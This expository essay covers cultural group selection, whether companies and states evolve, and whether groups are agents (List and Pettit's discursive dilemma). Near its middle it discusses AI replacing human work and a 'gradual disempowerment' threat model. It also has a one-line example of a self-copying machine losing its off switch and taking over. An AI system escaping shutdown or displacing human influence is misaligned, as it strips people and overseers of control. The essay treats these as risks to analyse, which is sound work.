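The biologist Stuart West and his colleagues object that models of group selection usually restate the theory of kin selection in other terms. They are right about the algebra. If we write *b* = *B* + *c* for the total benefit of helping, before subtracting the cost, the condition above becomes *F* > *c*/*b*. This is Hamilton's rule, which says that helping evolves when relatedness exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, with *F* in place of relatedness. But whichever terms we use, we still need evidence to determine how large *F* is for culture and whether competition between groups actually spread a particular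 custom.

West and colleagues also regard culture as part of how people behave, not as a separate cause of evolution. But customs can change which genes selection favours, as dairy farming did. Richerson and colleagues suggest that rules against antisocial behaviour may also have changed selection on human temperament, because people punished rule-breakers or avoided marrying them. They admit that no such effect has yet been confirmed for any gene related to behaviour.

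The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Richerson and colleagues' article in 2016 with commentaries and a reply. Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton argued that rival explanations could account for all the evidence the article gave for the theory. Turchin and Thomas Currie, who are sympathetic to the theory, called it plausible but wanted researchers to test its predictions on real-world data. In their reply, Richerson and colleagues maintained that the theory follows from Darwin's ordinary reasoning: groups differ, they keep their differences over time, and some differences affect their success.

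That reasoning shows that some cultural group selection must occur wherever the three conditions hold, but not how much. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure its importance against other causes of cooperation, such as kinship, reputation and reciprocity.

### Are people becoming parts of larger individuals?

In their preprint and a 2025 paper in *BioScience*, Waring and Wood make the much bolder proposal that humans are going through a transition in individuality, from individuals who evolve mainly through genes to groups that evolve mainly through culture. Biologists use this term for a change in which formerly independent units become parts of a new, larger unit of selection. This has happened several times in the history of life, as when cells combined to form bodies and when insects formed colonies in which most members don't reproduce.

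The hypothesis is that two changes reinforce each other. As culture solves more problems, people depend more on the groups that maintain it, such as states with hospitals and schools. Larger and better-organised groups then produce new cultural solutions faster. The hypothesis has three stages. First, genes for learning from others spread because they help individuals. Then genes and culture evolve together, as with cooking and smaller guts. Finally, culture solves problems before genes can respond, as when surgeons deliver babies who would once have died.

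Waring and Wood define two indices to track the change. The first is the share of people's traits that culture explains:

T_P = η²_C / (η²_C + η²_G)

Here η²_C is the share of the variation in a trait that cultural differences explain, and η²_G is the share that genetic differences explain. If culture explains 30% of the variation in some trait and genes explain 20%, T_P is 0.6. The second index is the share of the variation in fitness, roughly in how many surviving children people have, that lies between groups:

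T_ω = σ²_group / σ²_total

This is *F* calculated for fitness instead of customs. Both indices should start near 0, rise sharply in the second stage and approach 1 as the transition nears completion.

Waring and Wood believe that humans have recently entered the third stage, but they base this on examples rather than calculated values of the indices, so nobody can yet check the claim against numbers. They also write that genes still have an "overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits" and that fitness still varies greatly within societies. According to the University of Maine, they are developing mathematical models and plan a long-term project to collect data.

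Even with numbers, the indices could mislead, because they measure differences rather than dependence on groups. Suppose half of all people live in a country that averages two surviving children and half in one that averages four, with a standard deviation of two children in each. The variance is 1 between countries and 4 within them, so T_ω is 0.2. If both countries later averaged three, T_ω would fall to 0, even if nobody in either could survive without its hospitals. As good health care spreads, people can therefore become more dependent on groups while T_ω falls. T_P has the same problem, since a cultural practice that everyone shares explains none of the differences between people.

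A high T_ω would also not be enough to show selection. In the Price equation, groups must do better because of their customs. A country could have more surviving children than its neighbours because of better soil or fewer mosquitoes, which would raise T_ω without favouring any custom. Because the index counts surviving children, rich societies with excellent hospitals and low birth rates can also score as less successful than poorer ones.

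### Migration, overlapping groups and reproduction

The biologist Stephen Stearns thinks the human transition may have stalled. People move and marry between groups, which makes the groups more alike genetically, and trade makes them depend on each other. Waring and Wood reply that cultural groups can stay distinct while their genes mix. They cite the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the formation of a state mixed peoples who had been genetically more separate. Handley and Mathew cite figures in which the highest genetic *F* among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in that region is 0.002.

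The reply deals well with genetic mixing, since selection between cultural groups doesn't require genetic differences, but less well with trade, travel and mass media, which spread culture between groups too. Waring and Wood predict that cultural differences between groups will grow. But if most countries adopt the same vaccines, school subjects and accounting rules, selection between countries will have fewer cultural differences to act on.

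Eörs Szathmáry, who helped develop the theory of evolutionary transitions, thinks human groups are too short-lived for a transition "in a purely biological sense". Waring and Wood can accept this because their proposed transition is partly cultural. But cultural groups must also last for selection to act on them. A custom can spread by helping its group only if the group keeps it long enough to benefit, and states and companies often merge, split or change their rules.

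People also belong to several groups at once, whereas a liver cell belongs to one body. A nurse may be a citizen, a Catholic, a union member and an employee of the hospital her union is striking against, and each group may favour different behaviour. Waring and Wood accept that it is hard to predict which kind of group will matter most. But T_ω depends on how researchers define the groups, so its value could be quite different for nations and for religions.

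The most serious difficulty is that humans still have their own children. In a body, only eggs and sperm found a new generation, and most worker bees leave reproduction to a queen. Waring and Wood point to caesarean sections, surrogacy and laws about families as signs that groups increasingly control human reproduction, and they expect that groups will eventually reproduce as units. But needing a group in order to reproduce is very different from leaving reproduction to it. A mother who needs a surgeon still passes on her own genes, and the hospital does not produce a new hospital by treating her.

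A simpler explanation of human cooperation, which Waring and Wood attribute to Powers and colleagues, is that institutions make it in the individual's interest to cooperate. Someone who keeps to a contract because a court would enforce it can be a reliable member of a very large society while pursuing her own interests. Powers and colleagues count this as a completed transition and others call it incomplete, partly because they disagree about what a transition is. On either view, people can depend heavily on groups without becoming like the cells of a body.

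### When AI use helps the person but not the group

Individual and group selection can also favour opposite ways of using AI. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models this with Henrich's equation for cumulative culture, where α is the skill a typical learner loses in copying and β measures how much learners' results vary.

Zhong and colleagues compare people who use AI as a complement, asking it for advice but doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. They assume both uses reduce copying errors but also make people's results more alike, and that substitution has larger effects on both. In one comparison, α is 20% lower and β is 5% lower for complement users than for people without AI, while both are 50% lower for substitute users.

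Henrich's formula shows why these assumptions create a conflict. Suppose there are 1,000 learners and α is 7 times β without AI. In units of the original β, the results are:

| Everyone's use of AI | Average learner compared with the teacher | Change in the top score per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| Complement | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 |

The average substitute user gets closest to the teacher, so anyone comparing individuals would choose substitution. But complement users' results vary more, and the best of them give the next generation a better starting point. Like clearing the ditch, complement use also benefits people who did nothing to contribute, because everyone who learns from the best person shares the advantage, including substitute users.

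In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, people meet at random and are more likely to adopt the AI habits of someone more skilled. When the whole population mixes freely, substitution takes over. When two separate populations start with 10% substitute users and 10% complement users respectively, the substitute population is ahead at first, but the complement population overtakes it after 18 generations.

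The next simulation had 1,000 people in three groups. One group started without AI, one with some people who used it as a complement, and one with some who used it as a substitute. People learned skills only within their own group but could copy AI habits from outside it. In one run, where 85% of encounters were restricted to people's own groups, complement use spread through all three. Over 100 runs, it generally prevailed only when that share was above 90%. With weaker boundaries, substitution spread before the long-term advantage of variety could appear.

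Zhong and colleagues conclude that preserving boundaries between organisations and training more varied AI models could protect human experimentation. Boundaries strong enough to do this would be hard to maintain among people who use the same few AI products and read each other's work online. They could also do harm, since the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment did well because they exchanged members and combined ideas. Zhong and colleagues' model doesn't include this benefit of exchange between groups.

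The reductions in α and β are assumptions too. Some studies find that AI makes people's writing and ideas more alike, but nobody has measured its effect on learning over many generations. Zhong and colleagues add that AI might let people learn and try things more often, so that culture could reach a high level before the loss of variety slowed it down.

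## Whether organisations evolve

Selection may have acted on villages and ethnic groups, but it is less clear that it acts on companies, associations and governments. Organisations differ, but it is harder to establish whether they pass on their differences and whether those differences affect which organisations last or get copied. Claims that corporations face Darwinian selection, such as the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers's, depend on both being true.

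### Profit without foresight

Economists usually explain what firms do by assuming that managers maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that nobody can follow this rule when the future is uncertain. A manager may have to choose between a product that will probably earn a little and one that could earn a fortune or ruin the firm. Each choice has a range of possible results, so neither can be said to maximise profit. In his account, firms that make a profit survive and firms that keep making losses disappear, whatever their managers' reasons.

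He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise. If someone moves the petrol stations to another road, different travellers get through, though nobody has changed route. In the same way, an economist can predict which kinds of firm will do well after a change in taxes or wages, even if no manager understands why.

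A firm's long life is also poor evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins against each other, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years the players' heirs would still be playing about a dozen of the games.

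Alchian then reintroduced some purposeful behaviour. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a standard mark-up, and sometimes innovate by copying imperfectly. He called imitation, innovation and profit the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation now claim Alchian's article as support.

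### Routines as the inherited material

The economist Sidney Winter objected that Alchian had not explained how successful behaviour persists. If a firm makes money by accident, its managers don't know what to repeat and its rivals don't know what to copy. Winter and Richard Nelson offered an answer in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), proposing that firms inherit routines. These are regular ways of doing a job, such as checking in a hotel guest or deciding when to reorder a supermarket's milk, and an organisation keeps them while its staff come and go.

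New employees learn a routine from existing ones, and each may know only their own part of it. When a profitable firm opens a second branch, it uses the same routines there, so those routines make up a larger share of the industry's activity. When profits fall too low, managers look for better routines by experimenting or copying other firms. Firms therefore pass on routines they have learned as well as those they started with.

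### Replacement or adaptation

Suppose the share of a town's shops that accept cards rises from 20% to 80%. Cash-only shops may have bought card readers, or they may have closed while shops with readers opened. Only the closures and openings count as selection between shops.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman (1977), in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to how organisations adapt and too little to how they are replaced. Their approach, which became known as organisational ecology, starts from inertia. An established organisation is slow to change because it has money tied up in equipment, departments that defend their budgets, and customers and regulators who expect it to stay as it is. Kodak, for example, built a digital camera in 1975 but went on earning most of its money from film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012.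 But Fujifilm faced the same collapse in demand for film and survived by moving into medical equipment and cosmetics. By the end of the 1980s, many organisational ecologists considered changes inside existing organisations as important as foundings and failures.

### Franchises, branches and states

Franchising comes closest to biological reproduction. Ray Kroc opened a McDonald's in Illinois in 1955, modelled on the McDonald brothers' restaurant in California, and the company now has more than 40,000 restaurants. Franchisees run most of them and agree to follow detailed instructions, so a new restaurant inherits its menu, kitchen layout and training. Such close copying leaves little variation. Some of the most successful new products came from franchisees who departed from the menu. Jim Delligatti, for example, began selling the Big Mac near Pittsburgh in 1967. It spread because head office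 put it on the national menu, not because Delligatti's restaurants outlived the others.

Associations with chartered branches work similarly. Rotary International requires its local clubs to adopt a standard constitution, which used to restrict membership to men. In 1977 the club in Duarte, California, admitted three women, and Rotary International revoked its charter. The club sued, the US Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1987, and in 1989 Rotary voted to open all its clubs to women. The practice spread even though Rotary had expelled the one club that had adopted it. Branches inherit their rules faithfully, but decisions at the centre affect which practices spread far more than differences in how well branches do.

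No higher authority controls states, and they can destroy each other. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Most of the survivors could raise taxes and keep large armies, as one would expect from selection. But rulers also joined territories by marriage and treaty, and copied each other's armies and tax offices, so we can't tell from the count how much selection contributed. Since 1900, the number of states in Europe has nearly doubled because several empires and federations broke up.

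### How long companies last

Selection also needs turnover, and companies have plenty of it. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a financial database and as dead when it stopped. Half of the companies disappeared within about ten years, although the estimate ranges from 7 to 12 years depending on how one treats companies still alive in 2009. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 UK companies lasted the 70 years from 1948, which works out at a similar half-life of about 11 years.

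However, a company can disappear without failing. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45.1% of the deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8%. A buyer may close the acquired company or extend its methods to a much larger business, but either case counts as one death.

Daepp and colleagues conclude that a company's chance of disappearing in the next year hardly depends on its age. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that selection steadily picks out better companies. Suppose half of all new companies are robust, with a 3% chance of disappearing each year, and half are fragile, with a 15% chance. After twenty years, 93% of the survivors are robust, and the average death rate has fallen from 9% to below 4%. In one curve that Daepp and colleagues fitted to their data, the rate falls only from about 7% to 5.5% over the same period, though it reaches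 3% after forty years.

So companies probably do differ in lasting ways, but the differences seem to be modest, or rivals and new technology soon cancel them out. A few companies have lasted extraordinarily long. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi operated from 578 to 2006, which would be practically impossible if companies died at a constant rate. The data begin when a company lists its shares, so we can learn little from them about the small businesses that fail before then.

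### The Indian management trial

Lifespans can't show whether particular routines help. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues tested this with an experiment on large Indian textile firms. They gave randomly chosen plants free advice on management practices and compared these plants with a control group. Productivity in the advised plants rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and stocks of unused material shrank. Within three years the firms that received advice had opened more plants.

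Better routines therefore helped firms grow, as selection requires. But the firms had not adopted them earlier, mainly because they lacked information, and competition had not driven out the badly managed ones. Bloom's 2011 policy brief, also called *Does Management Matter?*, gives some reasons. India restricted foreign ownership and charged tariffs of 50% on Chinese imports. Its courts were so overloaded that owners could hardly prosecute a manager for fraud, so they were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family. As a result, a well-run firm with two brothers in charge might stay smaller than a badly run one with five.

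In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The advised plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors lacked time, but they were still well ahead of the control group. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Inheritance within these firms was therefore moderately good, while copying between them was poor. The differences between firms lasted long enough for selection to act on them, but competition was too weak for selection to have much effect.

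### Can complex adaptations build up?

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that selection could shape corporations much, even in a competitive market. He agrees that incompetent corporations go bankrupt, but compares this to the scarcity of short-lived stars in the night sky. Short-lived stars are scarce because they burn out sooner, but new stars don't inherit long lives from the stars that last.

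To build a complex adaptation, evolution has to add one improvement to another over many generations. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene with a 3% advantage, which takes 768 generations to spread. Another gene that depends on it can start to spread only after that. Improvements can accumulate in DNA because cells copy it with about one error in 100 million letters. Corporations have had ten generations at most, and a spin-off may resemble its parent only loosely. If the correlation between parent and spin-off is 0.5, it falls to 0.06 after four generations, so almost nothing remains of what selection favoured in the original company.

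He also argues that bankruptcy supplies very little information compared with human design. If half of all firms fail in each generation, survival supplies at most one bit per generation, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten generations supply at most ten bits, enough to pick out one design among 1,024. The fall from 500 European states to 25 supplies little more than four bits. But a page describing a factory's quality checks contains well over a thousand bits, and nearly all must have come from the people who designed the checks.

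One reader, George Weinberg, replied that other corporations can copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. If managers compare a hundred practices separately and keep the better version of each, one round can supply up to a hundred bits. A practice can also spread through an industry many times within the life of one firm. But another reader pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, decades after W. Edwards Deming and others began promoting it. Weinberg then softened "likely to be copied" to "conceivably could be". The Indian follow-up supports that caution, at least for management practices, which outsiders can see less easily than new products.

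Yudkowsky is right that whole firms copy themselves too loosely and too rarely to evolve. Practices can accumulate, but largely because people understand what they are copying and choose among alternatives. This is cultural evolution with much guided variation. Organisations contribute mainly by keeping routines in use after the people who devised them have gone.

Another reader's point, that selection can have large effects without building anything complex, matters more for AI. If one self-copying machine in a million lost its off switch, that simple change would be enough for its copies to take over.

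### What survival rewards

As Alchian stressed, a firm only has to do better than its actual rivals, so it can succeed while performing poorly if they perform worse. It can beat them by making good products, but harmful methods can work too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) mention the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence governments and public attitudes. Associations need members and subscriptions, and governments need taxes, soldiers and some degree of consent. Laws can change which behaviours help organisations survive.

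Alchian uses the example of wages to show how selection can change employment without anyone intending it. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to employ fewer people per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up employing fewer people per machine, even though no individual firm has changed. If AI makes it cheaper to operate with few employees, the same process would favour firms that have few. Having few employees is a simple trait that selection can spread in one step, and managers can also adopt it deliberately.

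### When institutions need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues fear that such competition could gradually deprive people of influence without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
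3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where existing incentives already harm people, AI systems may follow them more effectively.
5. Economies, governments and cultures affect each other, so a loss of influence over one spreads to the others.
6. People could end up unable to affect what happens to them, or even to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and for more than a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. Firms supply coffee because people have wages to buy it. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to oil states, which can listen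 less to their citizens because they depend less on taxing them.

Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. That danger is real, but the reply assumes that governments listen to citizens mainly because they need something from them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed oil-producing countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Neither is a full test, because Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of the state's dependence on its citizens is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

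The owners of AI companies would also still be people with wants of their own. As long as the law gives them the profits, firms have a reason to produce what people want to buy, though perhaps only what a few rich people want. Kulveit and colleagues allow for this in a milder version of their scenario, where people stay prosperous through investments or state payments but control a shrinking share of the economy. They think owners could lose control as well, because AI systems would make too many decisions, too quickly, for anyone to supervise.

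Their claim that those who resist replacing people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not" depends on how strong competition is. The Indian firms that ignored profitable practices survived for years behind tariffs, and governments could similarly protect human jobs. Such protection is expensive, and a country that chose it might fall behind its rivals. But conquest is now much rarer than in the centuries Tilly studied, so a country can be less efficient than its neighbours for a long time without disappearing.

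The argument also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in most kinds of work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed many people for work that machines couldn't do, those people would keep the power to strike, quit or refuse an order.

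## What makes a group an agent

An agent must represent the world and pursue goals. Some groups seem to do both, but philosophers disagree about whether the groups themselves do this or only their members. Evidence that organisations evolve does not show that they are agents, because selection can act on things that have no aims, such as a routine for checking in hotel guests that spreads through an industry.

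### From crowds to states

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) classes a simple robot as an agent, but not a sunflower. The sunflower turns to follow the sun, but it copes with only one kind of change. The robot stands fallen bottles and glasses upright on a table, so it has to detect what has fallen and adjust its movements to the size, shape and position of each object. For Pettit, the robot is an agent even if it sometimes knocks a glass to the floor, because it pursues its goal in varied circumstances and responds to what it detects.

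| Group | Does it represent the world? | Does it have goals? | Does it act on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd leaving a stadium | No, only its members do | No | No |
| Coffee market | In a sense, through prices | No | No |
| Hiring committee | Yes, in its judgments of candidates | Yes, from its employer | Yes, within its remit |
| Firm | Yes, in accounts and forecasts | Yes | Yes |
| State | Yes, in censuses and intelligence reports | Yes, though they often conflict | Yes, in some matters more than others |

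A frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee, so prices carry information about the world. But the goals belong to the buyers and sellers, and the market itself isn't trying to reach any particular price. The company that runs a coffee exchange is different, because it has a board, a budget and plans.

A hiring committee can compare candidates and make an offer, but it has no procedure for anything else. A firm can handle a much wider range of situations and keeps its plans when employees leave. A state can handle even more, but its parts can work against each other. From 1964 to 2004, the United States government both warned people against smoking and supported the price of tobacco.

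People can also act together without forming a group agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water and form a human chain to reach her. They share a goal and carry out a plan together, which philosophers call shared or joint action. But nothing about the group settles what it would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A lifeboat station, by contrast, has procedures for many kinds of emergency, and would still have them if half its crew changed.

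### Members and legal persons

Pettit accepts that ant colonies and beehives are group agents too, but their members follow more or less automatic programmes. Human members have to go along with the group knowingly, though not necessarily freely. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starvation is still part of the firm, provided she understands that her work contributes to what it does.

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A company's status as a legal person is no evidence that it has beliefs or goals, because the law can give this status to things that are not agents. In 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to speak on its behalf. A shell company with a bank account and no staff is also a legal person. An English sports club that has never incorporated is not one, though it may plan and act much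 as a company does.

### Three judges and three questions

Several people usually make the decisions in a firm, court or club, and they disagree. Legal scholars noticed in the 1980s that this causes a problem, which is the starting point for the best-known argument that such groups are agents in their own right.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

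| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court adopted all three majority views, it would declare that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. This happens because the two "yes" majorities are different pairs of judges, and only Judge 3 belongs to both.

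Pettit called the problem the discursive dilemma, because any group that discusses connected questions can run into it. The questions can come up at different meetings. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes commit it to the cuts, but a majority may well oppose them.

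### The theorem

List and Pettit prove that the problem also affects rules other than majority voting. They consider every rule for turning members' judgments into group judgments. The group has at least two members, who judge two separate claims, P and Q, the combined claim "P and Q", and the denial of that combined claim. In the example of the judges, P is "there was a valid contract" and Q is "he broke it". The rule has to meet three conditions.

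- **Universal domain.** The rule must work for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent. A court can't use a procedure that breaks down whenever its judges disagree in an awkward way.
- **Anonymity.** The rule must treat members alike. If two judges swapped all their answers, the court's judgments would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The rule must treat propositions alike. The group's judgment on each one depends only on what members think about that proposition, and in the same way for all of them. A court that decided one question by majority and another by unanimity would break this condition, and so would a court that worked out liability from the votes on the other two questions.

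For each claim, the group must also accept either the claim or its denial (completeness) but never both (consistency), and it must accept whatever its judgments logically imply. According to the theorem, no rule can satisfy all these requirements.

The three judges show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so two claims with equal support must get the same treatment. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two deny "P and Q". The court must therefore accept P, Q and the denial of "P and Q", or accept none of the three.

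1. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself.
2. If it accepts none, it has not denied "P and Q", so completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But this implies P, which it has not accepted.

The same thing can happen in larger groups. If we add one member who accepts both P and Q and another who rejects both, each of the three claims gains one supporter, so they still have equal support. We can repeat this to reach any odd number of members. If the number is even, half the members can accept "P and Q" and half deny it, and the rule must then accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

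This proof applies however many votes a claim needs, so rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity also fail, as would a rule under which the minority always won.

But the theorem doesn't establish how often the problem occurs. Sometimes the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all to one side of those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the one in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match hers, which are consistent.

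### Ways out and what they cost

A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the requirements. List and Pettit pay particular attention to giving up systematicity, as in a premise-based procedure. The judges vote only on whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it, and the court derives its verdict from the results. The court finds him liable and can give consistent reasons, even though two of its three judges think he isn't liable.

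A group's decision can even conflict with the view of every member. List and Pettit describe three employees who jointly own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee doubts a different premise, so each premise has a two-to-one majority. A premise-based procedure therefore approves the sacrifice, although all three employees oppose it.

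List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, but for different reasons. Some value its beauty, others its religious significance, and others the medicines its plants might yield. If no single reason has majority support, and there are no further reasons to consider, a premise-based procedure would refuse the protection that every member wants.

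The members also have to agree on which propositions are premises. An employee who is sure that the pay sacrifice would be foolish might take this as a reason to think the danger is small, instead of judging the danger first and then deciding on the sacrifice. List and Pettit acknowledge that what counts as a premise depends on people's background assumptions.

The other ways out have costs of their own:

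- A conclusion-based procedure lets the judges vote only on liability. The court clears the defendant but can't say whether this is because there was no contract or because he kept to it.
- Giving one person the final say guarantees consistency if that person is consistent, but it breaks anonymity.
- Requiring a large majority avoids contradictions, but leaves many questions open. With *k* connected questions, the majority has to be larger than (*k* − 1)/*k*. For the judges' three questions this is more than two-thirds, so all three must agree, and in the example the court would decide nothing.

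Pettit suggests a more flexible method, which he calls a straw-vote procedure. The group votes on questions as they arise and checks each result against its earlier decisions. If it finds a contradiction, the members discuss which decision to give up. The judges could reach any consistent set of answers this way, though they might fail to agree on one.

### From consistency to agency

List and Pettit developed their case for group agents most fully in their 2011 book, *Group Agency*. The central argument runs roughly as follows.

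1. A group that acts on connected questions must keep its judgments consistent and reach a judgment on most of them.
2. Its members will sometimes disagree as the three judges did.
3. When they do, the group can remain consistent and complete only by departing from the majority view on at least one question.
4. The group's attitudes therefore can't be read off its members' attitudes question by question.
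5. So we have to treat the group as an agent in its own right to understand what it does.

The third and fourth steps are sound. The fifth claims more than they support, because a group's attitudes that we can't read off one by one may still be easy to work out from all the members' attitudes taken together. For example, anyone who knows the judges' votes on the two premises and that the court uses a premise-based procedure can derive its verdict without supposing that the court has a mind.

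List and Pettit accept that a group is nothing more than its members and how they are organised. Their claim is about how to explain a group's behaviour, and they base it on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of agency. On this account, something is an agent if its behaviour is best interpreted by asking what it believes and wants. A chess player facing a computer is better off asking which piece it is trying to win than studying its circuits. Similarly, a supplier may predict a supermarket chain's next move from its strategy and finances without knowing how any of its directors voted.

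That is a good reason to treat the chain as an agent, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. If all the directors agreed about everything, anyone could infer the chain's attitudes from theirs, but the chain would still have forecasts and goals and act on them. The theorem matters for the further claim that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members.

### Whether real groups face the problem

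In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) question the first two steps with evidence from the International Accounting Standards Board. More than a hundred countries have adopted the board's rules for company accounts. The evidence comes from interviews with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor.

Two men, one of whom also sat on the board, chose its first 14 members. One of those members said the two had picked people who were largely "of like mind". The board later split into two camps over whether companies should value what they own and owe at current market prices. Supporters called their opponents "dinosaurs", and the opponents called them "space cadets". Alexander and Morley conclude that universal domain doesn't describe such groups, because selection and group loyalty rule out many combinations of views.

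If members always vote with their camp, majority voting keeps the group's views consistent, because the larger camp wins every vote and its own views are consistent. But a group can't count on having such camps. Alexander and Morley point out that someone who wanted to abolish financial reporting would be unlikely to join an accounting board, but the discursive dilemma can arise without such unusual views. All three judges hold ordinary opinions, and a court can't choose its judges so that they never disagree in this way.

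The evidence about consistency is a bigger problem for List and Pettit. The board withdrew a proposed standard after critics noticed that the standard's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own conceptual framework. Another standard, which the board had published, used a very similar definition at the time. Alexander and Morley attribute this inconsistency to the difficulty of thinking through many pages of rules.

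If groups often tolerate contradictions, the theorem could support the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit's. Perhaps groups do take their attitudes from their members by simple rules, and are sometimes irrational as a result. List and Pettit reply that contradictory judgments can't guide action. This is true when the contradiction affects a single decision. A court, for example, must either order the defendant to pay or not. But people have inconsistent beliefs too, and manage well enough as long as the conflicting beliefs affect different decisions. The accounting board may be an imperfect agent in the same way.

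Alexander and Morley also deny that a group becomes irreducible when it breaks systematicity. A person usually decides what to believe partly by considering how it fits with her other beliefs, so it would be odd to expect a group's judgment on one question to depend only on its members' views on that question. When the judgment depends on more than that, we can often explain why by looking at the individuals involved. This is a strong objection to the fifth step because it challenges only the inference from the theorem to irreducibility, not the theorem itself.

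### Strategic voting

Members may also prevent the dilemma from arising by misrepresenting their views. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021) argues that they have good reason to, because they can often get the decision they want this way.

His main example is a university committee that will give a lecturer a permanent post only if she is good at both research and teaching. One member thinks she is good at both, the second thinks she is good only at research, and the third only at teaching. If everyone votes honestly in a premise-based procedure, she gets the post. But the second member doesn't want her to have it and knows how the others will vote, so he votes that her research is poor. A majority has then voted against her research, and she doesn't get the post. The third member could achieve the same by voting against her teaching.

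Moen compares members who care about the final decision with members who care about which reasons the committee accepts:

| Procedure | Members vote honestly | Members care about the decision | Members care about the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | She gets the post | She doesn't | She does |
| Conclusion-based | She doesn't get it | She doesn't | She does |

The committee's procedure affects the outcome when members vote honestly, but only their preferences affect it when they vote strategically. Moen concludes that the members control the committee's judgments, so its procedure doesn't give it a mind of its own.

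The last column is less secure than the others. In a conclusion-based procedure, Moen expects the second and third members to vote for the post because this commits the committee to the strength each believes she has. But it also commits the committee to the strength each thinks she lacks. If the committee officially rejects both her research and her teaching whenever it refuses her the post, members who care equally about the two get their way on one of them whether or not she gets the post, so they have no reason to lie.

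Strategic voting can also lead a group to deny something that all its members believe. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against this premise and the party officially denies it. Moen argues that an agent should generally form true beliefs when the evidence is easily available, and that we can understand the party's failure to do so only by looking at its members.

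We need to look at the members to learn why the party denies global warming, but we can still easily predict that it will vote against limits on emissions. Its official statement may be a poor guide to what it treats as true, just as a person's public statements sometimes are.

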